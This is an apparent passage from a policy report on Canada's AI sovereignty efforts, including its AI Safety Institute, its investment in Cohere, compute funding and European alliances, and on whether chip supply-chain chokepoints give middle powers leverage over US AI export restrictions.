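Canada's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, about a twelfth of the British institute's budget. Some of its research goes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and some through the government's National Research Council. Canada has strong AI researchers, but its institute has much less money than Britain's to hire them or build test networks like Zero Energy.

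The Canadian institute has also had less access. It did not take part in the April safety testing of Mythos, although Canada's federal government later received the model for its own cyber defence. A government that only uses a model can protect its systems, but may have little chance to influence the model's safeguards before release.

Australia, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar bodies. Most such institutes have no power to act on what they find. An international network began work in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Kenya, the European Union and the United States. It lets members compare methods and run tests together, so a small institute does not have to design every test itself. Its first joint exercise used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta that every member could obtain without negotiating access.

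Members cannot pool access as easily, because a developer that gives the British institute an unreleased model has not agreed to share it with nine others. A developer would find it harder to refuse a joint demand for early access than a request from Britain alone. But The Next Web notes that the US government could see a British-led network as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

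Smaller institutes have more freedom with open-weight models. Canada could run the next Kimi model on its own computers, repeat the tests as often as it liked and publish everything it found. It could then tell Canadian hospitals and power companies which attacks to prepare for.

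## Canada's stake in Cohere and its partnership with Europe

On 29 October 2026 Mark Carney announced that the Canadian government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own general-purpose models. The next day Canada and the European Union launched an alliance that includes work on AI infrastructure. Canada wants to depend less on American suppliers after losing access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. An alternative would also help it bargain, because it would lose less if Washington cut off access again. How much less it would lose depends on how good Cohere's models are and on which parts of the system behind them Canada controls.

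### The deal

The government is buying shares as part of a larger funding round. Cohere (2026) announced the first part of the round that day and set a target of C$7 billion, or about US$5 billion. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the full round would value the company at C$35.7 billion. If Cohere reaches its target, the government's maximum investment would buy about 4.5 per cent of the company.

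Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, leads the round with about US$600 million. The investment arm of Bell, the Canadian telecoms company, is a new investor, while Nvidia had already backed Cohere. Cohere would not say how much of the C$7 billion investors had committed, but its chief financial officer told Bloomberg that the first part included "most of it".

In return for the public money, Cohere must stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). By 2030 it must also create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada. Other conditions cover research partnerships and continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. MobileSyrup's *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D,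 create 1,500 jobs* (2026) reports that Cohere has publicly pledged more than this.

The government will pay in stages and expects regular reports on jobs and investment. It can therefore put pressure on Cohere by withholding a payment, but this leverage will shrink with each payment it makes. With 4.5 per cent of the shares, it could not outvote the other investors. The contract may give it special rights, but venture capitalists were still asking about those rights and the milestones Cohere has to meet, according to BetaKit's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026).

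Cohere is also merging with Aleph Alpha, a German company that builds small language models for businesses and government agencies. The two signed an agreement on 16 September, and the combined company will use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*. Schwarz, an existing investor in Aleph Alpha, offered its money in April to support the merger. The deal was in its "final steps" on the day of Carney's announcement, according to BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026).

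The second headquarters makes the condition about Canada weaker than it sounds. Cohere could keep its head office in Toronto while moving much of its research to Berlin, as long as it met its targets for Canadian jobs and computing power. The published conditions also do not stop foreigners from owning most of the company. Canada could block a foreign takeover on national security grounds under the Investment Canada Act, but it already had that power before buying shares.

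### How far is Cohere from the frontier?

Recent benchmark scores comparing Cohere's models with the strongest American ones are hard to find. When Cohere released Command A in March 2025, it compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4o and China's DeepSeek-V3, and reported similar or better results on business tasks. OpenAI had already released stronger models that reason at length before answering, so Cohere was claiming to match models a step behind the frontier. The best models have improved considerably since then.

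Other evidence suggests a large gap. Outside estimates put the computing power used to train Cohere's models below California's threshold for a frontier model. In its announcement, the government says the money will let Cohere develop "far more advanced models", which implies that Cohere needs them.

The investment is unlikely to close the gap. The whole C$7 billion round is less than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, and Cohere must also use it to pay staff and other costs. The C$1.7 billion that Cohere must commit to Canadian computing infrastructure by 2030 equals about nine days of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

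Cohere does not need the best model for most of what it sells. Its products include North, an AI assistant for office work, and models that search, translate or prepare documents. Its Command A model can run on two Nvidia chips, so a bank can install it on its own servers and keep customers' records there. Cohere says it has 300 customers, including the Royal Bank of Canada and the Japanese technology company Fujitsu. Its revenue was US$240 million in 2025, according to Deutscher, and Dina reports that its annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165 per cent in the year to September 2026.

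If the June cut-off happened again, a Canadian ministry could probably use Cohere's models to summarise reports or search its files. But a cyber defence agency, where losing the American models would do more damage, would still lack a good substitute for Mythos 5.

Canada could also get some of this protection without owning part of a developer, by running an open-weight Chinese model such as Kimi K3 on computers in Canada. However, Cohere provides customer support and answers to Canadian courts, and some agencies would refuse to use a Chinese model at all. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best models. As long as they continue, Canada has a greater shortage of computers than of models to run on them.

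### Public money for computing power

Canada's 2026 budget, published a week after the Cohere announcement, promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of sovereign compute, measured by the electricity the data centres can use. Canada has only about 300 megawatts of AI capacity today, according to BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026).

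The government would use "offtake agreements" (promises to buy a supplier's future output) and "backstops" (guarantees to cover a loss) to get the 500 megawatts built, rather than build the capacity itself. A data centre company needs large, reliable customers before a bank will lend it the money to build, so it will usually choose an established foreign firm over a start-up that might be bankrupt in two years. Sean Mullin, the former adviser to the prime minister, calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem for small Canadian companies.

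Suppose five start-ups together agree to buy C$100 million of computing power a year, and the government guarantees their payments. If they all survive, the government pays nothing. If two fail, it has to pay their share or find another customer. Finding one would be easy today because computing power is scarce. The founder of one AI company told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price". If demand for AI fell, more of the start-ups would fail and new customers would be much harder to find.

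The government also has a C$1 billion AI Compute Access Fund, which pays part of the bill when a Canadian company rents computing power. It announced new rules for the fund on 26 November. *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the fund pays up to 80 per cent if the cloud provider counts as sovereign and up to 50 per cent if it is the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company. Both kinds of provider previously qualified for 67 per cent. To count as sovereign, a provider must be incorporated in Canada, have Canadian owners and operators, make its decisions in the country, and store and process data there.

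The new rates give Canadian providers a large advantage. A start-up with a C$1 million bill from Amazon's Canadian subsidiary would pay C$500,000 itself. It would pay the same amount if a Canadian-owned provider charged C$2.5 million for the same work. This may help domestic companies grow, but it could also use up the fund on expensive computing power. At the 80 per cent rate, C$1 billion covers C$1.25 billion of bills, compared with C$2 billion at the 50 per cent rate.

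The third part of the plan is a public supercomputer, for which the government has set aside C$890 million. It expects to choose a university or non-profit organisation early in 2027 to lead the project (McLauchlan 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*).

American companies are spending far more, including in Canada. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta. The Cohere stake, the access fund and the supercomputer together come to about C$3.5 billion, little more than a quarter of that. That total excludes the 500 megawatts, which private companies would mostly pay for.

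Those 500 megawatts would be less than half the capacity planned for one current frontier site, the campus OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, which its builders planned at about 1.2 gigawatts. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and cooling, so 500 megawatts could run about 350,000 of them, a fifth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Newer chips would do more with the same electricity, but many Canadian companies would be sharing them, and OpenAI will have grown too. Mullin considers the target reasonable, though he thinks it may meet only a small part of Canadian demand by 2028 or 2029.

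Bell plans a data centre in Saskatchewan as large as the Abilene site. It would be Canadian-owned, but Bell could still sell most of the capacity to American developers. Canada would then gain jobs and tax revenue but little computing power for its own companies.

### Which layers would Canada control?

An AI service depends on several layers of technology, and a supplier of any layer may be able to interrupt it. A federal department might, for example, use Cohere's North to search its files. The software could run on a Canadian cloud service in a data centre that Bell owns.

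| Layer | Supplier in the example | Who has legal control |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, using TSMC's factories | Mainly the United States |
| Data centre | Bell | Canada |
| Cloud service | A Canadian-owned provider | Canada |
| Model | Cohere's Command | Mainly Canada |
| Application | Cohere's North | Mainly Canada |

Canada has the least control over the chips. Nvidia is an American company, and US export rules can cover its chips even though a Taiwanese company makes them. The US government could refuse to license exports of new chips or attach conditions to a licence. Canada's federal rules on sovereign compute don't require Canadian chips, and few Canadian data centres could qualify if they did.

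The data centre is easier to control because Canadian law governs the building, its owner and its electricity supply. Control of the cloud layer depends on which provider the department chooses. If the department rented servers in Montreal from Microsoft, a US court could order Microsoft to hand over the department's data under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data that American providers hold abroad. A Canadian-owned provider with no American business would be much harder for a US court to compel.

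Cohere has not always used Canadian suppliers. In December 2024 the government promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing power in a new Canadian data centre, and Cohere chose CoreWeave, an American cloud company, to run the centre. Under the access fund's new rules, such an arrangement would qualify only for the lower rate.

The model and the application are only "mainly" Canadian because Cohere's offices and customers in the United States give American authorities some influence over the company. But those authorities could not easily do what they did to Anthropic in June, because a customer with its own copy of Command's weights can keep running the model even if Cohere has to stop supplying updates.

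Data also has to travel between the department and the servers. About 80 per cent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States, according to research that McLauchlan cites. Encryption protects the contents of most of it, but a failure or an order at an American hub could still cause delays.

The main benefit of this arrangement is that it would give Canada time to respond to US restrictions. When Washington restricted Fable 5, Canadian customers lost it the same night. If Washington blocked chip sales to Canada, the department's existing chips would keep the AI service running for several years while the government negotiated or looked for other suppliers. Cohere would feel the effects sooner, because a developer that cannot buy new chips quickly falls behind those that can. Canada would still need American chips to improve the service.

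### What Canada and the EU agreed

The Canada-EU summit in Montreal ended on 30 October with a partnership called the Alliance for the Future. It covers energy, defence and trade as well as technology, and the leaders announced more than twenty measures. *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (Scott, 2026) found that only three of the technology measures had gone beyond proposals.

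Canada's link with Europe most relevant to AI is its membership of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, which runs 14 supercomputers. Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on them, including on JUPITER in Germany, one of the most powerful in the world. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, described this as access to computing power that "no one can build alone". He also said Canada would be open to adding its own public supercomputer to the network.

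JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly the same generation as the H100, or about 1.4 per cent of what OpenAI could use at the end of 2025. Scientists across Europe share it for work such as climate modelling, so no Canadian company could reserve it for months to train a large model. It will be most useful for research and smaller models. Using it would spread Canada's risk across more data centres, but the chips would still be American.

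The other two measures are agreements on digital trade and competition. Negotiators have finished both, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). The trade agreement, which was not yet in force when Scott wrote, should make it easier for companies to sell online between Canada and the EU. It could help Cohere sell in Europe, but it leaves each side free to regulate its own digital economy. The competition agreement will help Canadian and European authorities act against companies that operate in both markets, which could matter if they ever investigate the same American developer.

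The plans for AI are less definite. Canadian and European Union leaders say in their *Joint Statement* (2026) that they will "carry out joint work" on the technology behind AI, from cloud services and computing power to data and models. Scott counts the AI infrastructure and new undersea internet cables among the proposals. He thinks all the countries involved might have to invest tens of billions of dollars to make the wider partnership work.

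The two sides also want to work towards recognising each other's AI safety assessments. A developer that had passed an assessment in Europe would then not have to repeat it in Canada, which could save time for both sides' small testing teams. But Canada does not legally require developers to have their models assessed. Unless that changes, it would mostly be accepting European results, with few of its own to offer.

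Canada's new relationship with the EU could eventually matter more than any of these measures. Carney wants Canada to become the EU's first "associate member", and the two sides aim to define what that means by their 2027 summit, according to Xinhua's *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"* (2026). Norway has close access to the EU's market without being a member, but it has to adopt many EU laws it cannot vote on. If Canada accepted similar terms, the AI Act might apply there too, giving Canadians protections that their own parliament has failed to enact. Nobody has yet proposed that Canada go so far, and doing so would give Washington another reason to object.

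### The alliance with Germany

Canada's work with Germany began in December 2025 with a Digital Alliance, which the two countries' digital ministers announced at a G7 meeting in Montreal (Government of Canada, *Joint statement by Canada’s Minister Solomon and Germany’s Minister Wildberger*, 2025). Karsten Wildberger, the German minister, said there that neither Canada nor Europe was large enough to compete alone, according to The Logic.

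In February 2026, Canadian and German ministers signed a declaration on AI and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) says the two countries will cooperate on secure computing infrastructure, research and training. It calls the document a "declaration of intent", a form governments use to state shared aims without taking on legal duties.

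The alliance has since led to funding decisions. When Solomon visited Berlin in November, the two ministers discussed their countries' recent announcements that they would invest in LawZero and support Cohere's growth, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). LawZero is a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal to develop safer AI. The ministers also discussed common AI standards, but the Canadian account mentions no agreement on them.

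The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha may tie Canada and Germany together more firmly than their declarations do, because a future government could easily ignore a statement of intent, but splitting a company with staff, customers and investors in both countries would be expensive. The merger also gives Cohere a better chance of selling to German agencies, which might otherwise have treated it as just another foreign supplier.

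Shared ownership has a drawback for Canada, though. If computing power ran short, Canadian and German agencies could both expect Cohere to serve them first. Canada has a small stake and a list of conditions, while Schwarz is leading the funding round and runs its own cloud business in Germany. The two governments would need to agree in advance on how Cohere should divide its capacity in a crisis.

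### Was Cohere a good investment?

The C$1.6 billion is probably the largest equity investment Canada's federal government has ever made in a private technology company. It is three times the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which has a similar purpose. Critics told BetaKit that this was too much to risk on one firm, and some objected to the government favouring particular companies at all.

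The price adds to the risk. Investors valued Cohere at US$7 billion in September 2025 and at about three times as much a year later, or about 85 times its 2025 revenue. If its value fell back to US$7 billion, a C$1.6 billion stake would be worth about C$440 million, unless the contract gives the government some protection. But Cohere is growing fast, and the government would share in the profits if that continued.

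Carney describes the stake as a commercial investment made alongside private companies. Their participation is some evidence that the price is reasonable, but several of them have other reasons to support Cohere. Nvidia sells the chips that Cohere's models run on. Bell is a Cohere customer and wants to fill its data centres, and Schwarz can offer the models to its own cloud customers. All three could benefit even if the shares did badly, and so could Canada if it values an independent supplier. It is therefore hard to judge the investment by its financial return alone.

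Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a group that campaigns for economic growth, objects instead that the government will now own shares in companies it also funds, buys from and regulates (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*). The direct financial conflict is small. If a department gave Cohere a C$100 million contract and half of that was profit, the government's share would be only about C$2 million. The political conflict is more serious, because ministers who have called Cohere a national champion would be embarrassed if their departments preferred a competitor. Officials may therefore find it hard to choose a better American product, or to publish poor safety test results for a Cohere model.

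Solomon replied that Canada was "not gonna wait for others to build the AI" and that it was his job to give companies reasons to stay in the country. He has also said the government will take stakes in other technology companies. That might reduce the favouritism towards Cohere, but it would extend the conflict of interest to more companies. The government could address part of Hargreaves's objection by letting an independent body manage the shares and publishing the terms of each deal.

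The argument for keeping companies in Canada is strongest for AI chips, where the country has already lost companies. Canadians founded Taalas and Tenstorrent, but Soltys lists both among firms that foreign buyers acquired or that moved to the United States. Keeping Cohere would not replace them. Much of the C$1.7 billion that Cohere must commit to infrastructure will probably go to Nvidia, which would then be both an investor in Cohere and its main supplier. FTC staff raised similar concerns about cloud companies that finance AI developers and get much of the money back as sales.

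Nvidia has a commercial interest in keeping Cohere supplied, so the greater risk comes from the US government's control over Nvidia's exports. Canada could reduce that risk a little by buying some chips from other designers. McIntyre reports that Tenstorrent is lobbying the Canadian government for data centre funding and contracts to supply sovereign AI. But even a Canadian chip designer would need foreign factories, because Canada has none that can make the most advanced chips.

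## Supplies US firms need: chipmaking tools, memory and Gulf capital

Canada cannot make advanced AI chips without foreign factories, and the United States also depends heavily on them. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but making them takes Dutch machines, Japanese materials, South Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. American developers also raise some of their money in the Gulf. A supplier that refused to sell could seriously damage the American AI industry. Yet the governments that protested against the June 2026 cut-off did not threaten to withhold supplies, and most of the pressure over chip supplies has come from Washington and Beijing.

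### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half the world's wafers. A factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the silicon. The factory repeats these steps dozens of times to build the chip in layers.

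The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML can make the lithography systems for the most advanced chips (Science Business, *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*). ASML relies on the German company Zeiss for its mirrors and on its own factory in San Diego for the light source. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns, though a factory can get finer results by exposing the same layer several times. China's most advanced factories use this method because they cannot buy EUV machines.

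TSMC does most of this work for Nvidia and its competitors. It has started making some AI chips in Arizona, but most of its advanced factories are still in Taiwan.

The processor also needs fast access to a model's parameters while the model runs, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, right beside the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most HBM. The finished package also contains an insulating film from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. Companies, most of them Taiwanese, then build the packages into servers for data centres.

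Industry estimates for 2025 give a rough idea of who could block whom:

| Supply | Main suppliers | Share of world supply | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100 per cent | None |
| Photoresist | Several Japanese companies | About 90 per cent | Small producers elsewhere |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90 per cent | Samsung, Intel |
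| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About 80 per cent | Micron (United States) |
| Insulating film for chip packages | Ajinomoto (Japan) | Over 95 per cent | Very small rivals |

If South Korea had stopped exporting memory in 2026, Micron could not have filled the gap. In October 2025 SK Hynix said customers had already claimed all the memory it would make in 2026, and Micron's HBM was selling out too. Clayton and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a supplier loses much of its power once its share falls to about 85 per cent. South Korea should have little hold over American memory buyers by that rule, but a rival supplier only helps those buyers if it has memory left to sell.

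The shortage spread to ordinary memory as factories moved capacity to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because each gigabyte of HBM takes about as much capacity as three gigabytes of ordinary memory. Phone and computer makers had to compete for what was left, which raised their costs and prices in 2026. SK Hynix and Samsung have used their strong position to raise prices and sign long-term contracts. That has made South Korea richer but has not obviously given its government more say over American AI.

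### Why suppliers rarely threaten to stop

An export ban would hurt the suppliers first, because they would lose revenue from their US customers. TSMC earns about three-quarters of its revenue from North American companies, and SK Hynix earns well over half of its revenue in the United States. Both are among the largest employers and taxpayers in their countries.

A cutoff may also take too long to hurt the buyer. If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines, TSMC could keep using those it has, and Nvidia might not notice a shortage for a year or more. Refusing to repair existing machines would work faster, as would withholding photoresist, which spoils within months, so factories cannot build up large stocks.

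These countries' reliance on the United States for defence makes such a threat even less plausible. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and more in Japan, Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and the Netherlands is a member of NATO. None of them could be sure that a dispute over access to AI models would not affect American support for its defence.

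The suppliers also need the chips that their exports help to make. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Brookings. A Japanese ban on photoresist exports could therefore delay Japan's own AI projects.

Finally, buyers look for substitutes when supply is restricted. In 2019, after South Korean courts ordered Japanese companies to compensate people they had used as forced labour during the Second World War, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. One was hydrogen fluoride, a gas used for etching and cleaning. South Korean companies found other suppliers, and their government paid for new domestic production. By 2020 South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride were more than 80 per cent below their 2018 level. Photoresist, another of the three, was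 much harder to replace, but Japan soon resumed licensing its export.

Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president offered to compensate the victims through a Korean foundation. Japan got much of what it wanted, but it took almost four years, and some Japanese exporters permanently lost business. The change of government in South Korea probably mattered more than the controls.

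### How American law reaches Dutch machines

American export controls can apply to a machine that never enters the United States. They generally cover a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. The foreign direct product rule also covers certain goods made abroad with American software, technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. In 2020 Washington used this rule to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, then TSMC's second-largest customer. TSMC complied because its factories could not run without American tools.

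Washington has pressured the Netherlands over ASML since 2018, when a Chinese chipmaker ordered an EUV machine. Reuters reported in 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed the sale but, after American pressure, did not renew the licence when it expired in 2019. ASML never delivered the machine. In October 2022 the United States barred its own companies from selling many chipmaking tools to China, then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Both introduced controls in 2023, and the Dutch controls restricted some DUV machines.

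That October the US government went further and claimed control over exports of two older ASML models because they contained American parts. A year later the Dutch government began requiring its own export licences for them, so ASML could apply to The Hague instead of Washington. The Netherlands regained the licensing decision, but only by adopting much the same restriction.

China has pressed the Dutch in the opposite direction. Days after they published their 2023 rules, Beijing announced controls on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. There is no public sign that the Dutch government has ever threatened to withhold ASML's machines from American companies or their suppliers to win concessions.

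American pressure on allies may soon come with a legal deadline. In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in Congress. The House text, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give allies that make advanced chipmaking tools 150 days to match American controls on selling and servicing them in China. US officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was making real progress. If the ally still missed the deadline, they would have to apply American controls to its tools. The law would expire after five years.

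The bill's definitions would make it very hard for a toolmaker to avoid its controls. They lower the threshold for American content from the usual 25 per cent to zero and also cover any product containing a chip presumed to come from American technology, software or equipment. For example, if a €60 million DUV machine contained €1 million of controlled American parts, the bill would cover it, even though those parts make up less than 2 per cent of its value. If the toolmaker removed them, a single chip in the control system could still bring the machine under the bill.

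A company that ignored such controls could face fines, lose access to American technology and have assets seized, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* ASML makes its EUV light sources in California, so it could not easily risk this. ChinaTalk also says that the US government used to tighten its own rules first and give the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, but that Congress now thinks this grace period is over.

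The bill would stop ASML from selling any of its immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind, in China. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), though more recent reports put its share at about a fifth. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that the restrictions would make Chinese companies develop their own tools faster. He has an interest in saying so, and China was already spending heavily on such tools, but Japan's experience with South Korea gives his argument some support.

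The Dutch objection is mainly about who decides on chip controls. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, accepted Washington's concern about Chinese military use but warned against "cooperation by force" (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*).

Congress may pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill. In early December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was about to return to Washington to argue against it. Dutch lobbying may have contributed to the doubts, but Gallego still expected enough support in Congress for further restrictions on China. Controversy over possible smuggling of Nvidia chips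 had also intensified the debate.

### Pax Silica

The United States has also tried to organise its suppliers through the Pax Silica alliance, which it launched in December 2025. Members cooperate on the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI needs, aiming to rely less on China. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists the founders as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Canada, Taiwan and the EU attended the launch as guests.

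Membership grew to 25 signatories by August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pax Silica* that members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, and that the group pushes them towards joint projects and coordinated export controls. The declaration they sign is not legally binding. Some observers have called the group a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints against outsiders, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), though the State Department has always described it as more about AI than chips.

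European governments disagreed about whether to join Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were in favour, while France and several others worried that joining would limit the EU's freedom to set its own rules on exports and foreign investment (Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*). French critics described the plan as colonisation. Supporters replied that Europe does not make enough advanced chips and could shape the rules only from inside, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*.

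Before it signed, the European Commission sought confirmation that Washington would guarantee the EU's access to advanced chips "without any export restrictions", as quoted in Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join*. The EU had already agreed in 2025 to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, so it was seeking assurance about a purchase that Washington also wanted.

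On 25 June 2026, while the US order blocking foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in force, the Commission announced that it had signed the non-binding declaration. The EU could have withheld its signature until it regained access to the models, but there is no public sign that it tried. The Netherlands also signed in late June, during the same visit in which Sjoerdsma protested against the MATCH Act. The signatures may have mattered too little to the US to win either concession. Still, Washington wanted ASML's home country in the group, and delaying would have harmed the Dutch much less than an export ban.

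Washington may now want a firmer commitment. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate, looser American statement on AI (carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*). The department wrote that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first.

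The main target was evidently the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in chips, had joined both groups. But the draft does not name China, and Brookings warns that the wording is broad enough to cover cooperation among middle powers that is unrelated to China.

The Canada-EU plan to share supercomputers overlaps with Pax Silica's work on AI infrastructure, and sharing computers full of Nvidia chips seems unlikely to conflict with American expectations. A joint European, Japanese and South Korean agreement on when to restrict exports of chipmaking tools would be much more likely to conflict with them, but that kind of agreement would also give those countries the most leverage.

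### The Emirates' bargain

The United Arab Emirates has used its money, cheap energy and land for data centres to bargain for AI chips, though it makes none of their parts. It has done this by offering American companies more business rather than threatening to take any away.

Trump announced the agreement in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build a five-gigawatt campus of data centres, with ten times the sovereign compute capacity that Canada hopes to add. Reuters reported that the preliminary terms would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates and to tighten their rules against passing American technology to others.

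The chips have arrived more slowly than the announcement suggested. Washington issued the first export licences under the agreement in October 2025, for American companies rather than G42. In November it allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, about a third of what the company would receive in one year under the reported terms. The first 200 megawatts of the campus, which OpenAI plans to use, were due in 2026 and make up 4 per cent of the planned total.

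Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, credits the Emirates with persuading Washington to abandon the Biden administration's Diffusion rule, which would have limited their chip imports. He called this the only serious AI diplomacy by a middle power up to then. The timing fits, because the Trump administration announced the end of the rule two days before the deal. But Nvidia had also lobbied hard against the rule, and Trump's officials had their own objections, so the administration might have dropped it anyway.

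American developers value Gulf money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. In July 2025 *Wired* published a message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf money. He also worried that investors could gain influence by holding out the promise of more money later. This influence may be weaker than it looks, because money is easier to replace than an EUV machine. A developer that loses one investor can turn to others, as long as investors remain enthusiastic about AI.

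The Emirates could also turn to China. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies until it agreed to cut those ties, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. American officials could reasonably fear that G42 would return to Huawei if they rejected it. Few European governments could credibly make that threat, and the Emirates made its own less credible by joining Pax Silica in January 2026.

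The Emirates gets less independence in return than the size of the campus implies. American companies would control about four-fifths of the chips, and the US government must license each export. The Emirates would gain jobs, revenue and fast connections to American models, but Washington could still stop the supply of new chips.

### Should middle powers use these supplies as leverage?

Winter-Levy and colleagues think finding leverage at supply-chain chokepoints is valuable in almost every future they consider, especially where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing. The United States would then have strong reasons to restrict its best models, but a country that supplied something essential would be harder to cut off. That country would not need to make a threat, since American officials could work out the risk for themselves.

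China has shown that open pressure can work. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, but within three weeks the two governments reached a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States reduced some tariffs and suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese-owned companies.

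The Netherlands would find this hard to copy. China earned only a few billion dollars from rare earths and the magnets made from them in 2024, about 0.1% of its exports, so it could stop selling them at little cost. ASML, by contrast, earned more than €11 billion from EUV machines alone in 2025. Unlike the Netherlands, China also does not depend on American troops for its defence.

Brookings argues that middle powers should not treat their supplies as leverage, because that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. Washington could respond with tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment. Brookings still wants the dependence to be more visible, so that both sides have a reason for restraint. Leicht is also doubtful about the strongest form of pressure, restricting ASML's exports. He thinks this might be against Dutch and European economic interests, but could still appeal to governments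 as a "desperation move" if they were left behind by AI.

If the Dutch government had stopped ASML's EUV deliveries to try to end the June 2026 cut-off, the move would have been very expensive and too slow to restore access. ASML delivers about four of these machines a month, worth roughly €1 billion in total. American developers would not have run short of chips during the eighteen days that the controls lasted. Washington could have responded immediately by blocking exports of the light sources from San Diego, which would have left ASML unable to complete new machines for anyone.

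A coalition could make a more credible threat, because Washington would find it harder to punish the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea together. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law, already lets it restrict exports in response to economic pressure. But member states first have to agree that coercion has taken place, and they could not easily agree even on joining Pax Silica. Japan and South Korea would also have to trust European governments not to make a separate deal.

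Suppliers could get more by setting milder conditions. The Netherlands could offer to cooperate more closely on controls against China if Washington dropped the MATCH Act's claim over Dutch machines. South Korea could make long-term memory contracts conditional on a US promise to give notice before cutting off access to a model. These offers would give US officials something they want, and neither side would have to stop trading if the talks failed. The resulting agreements might not bind a US president in an emergency, but they would give an ally a specific promise to appeal to, which Canada lacked in June 2026.

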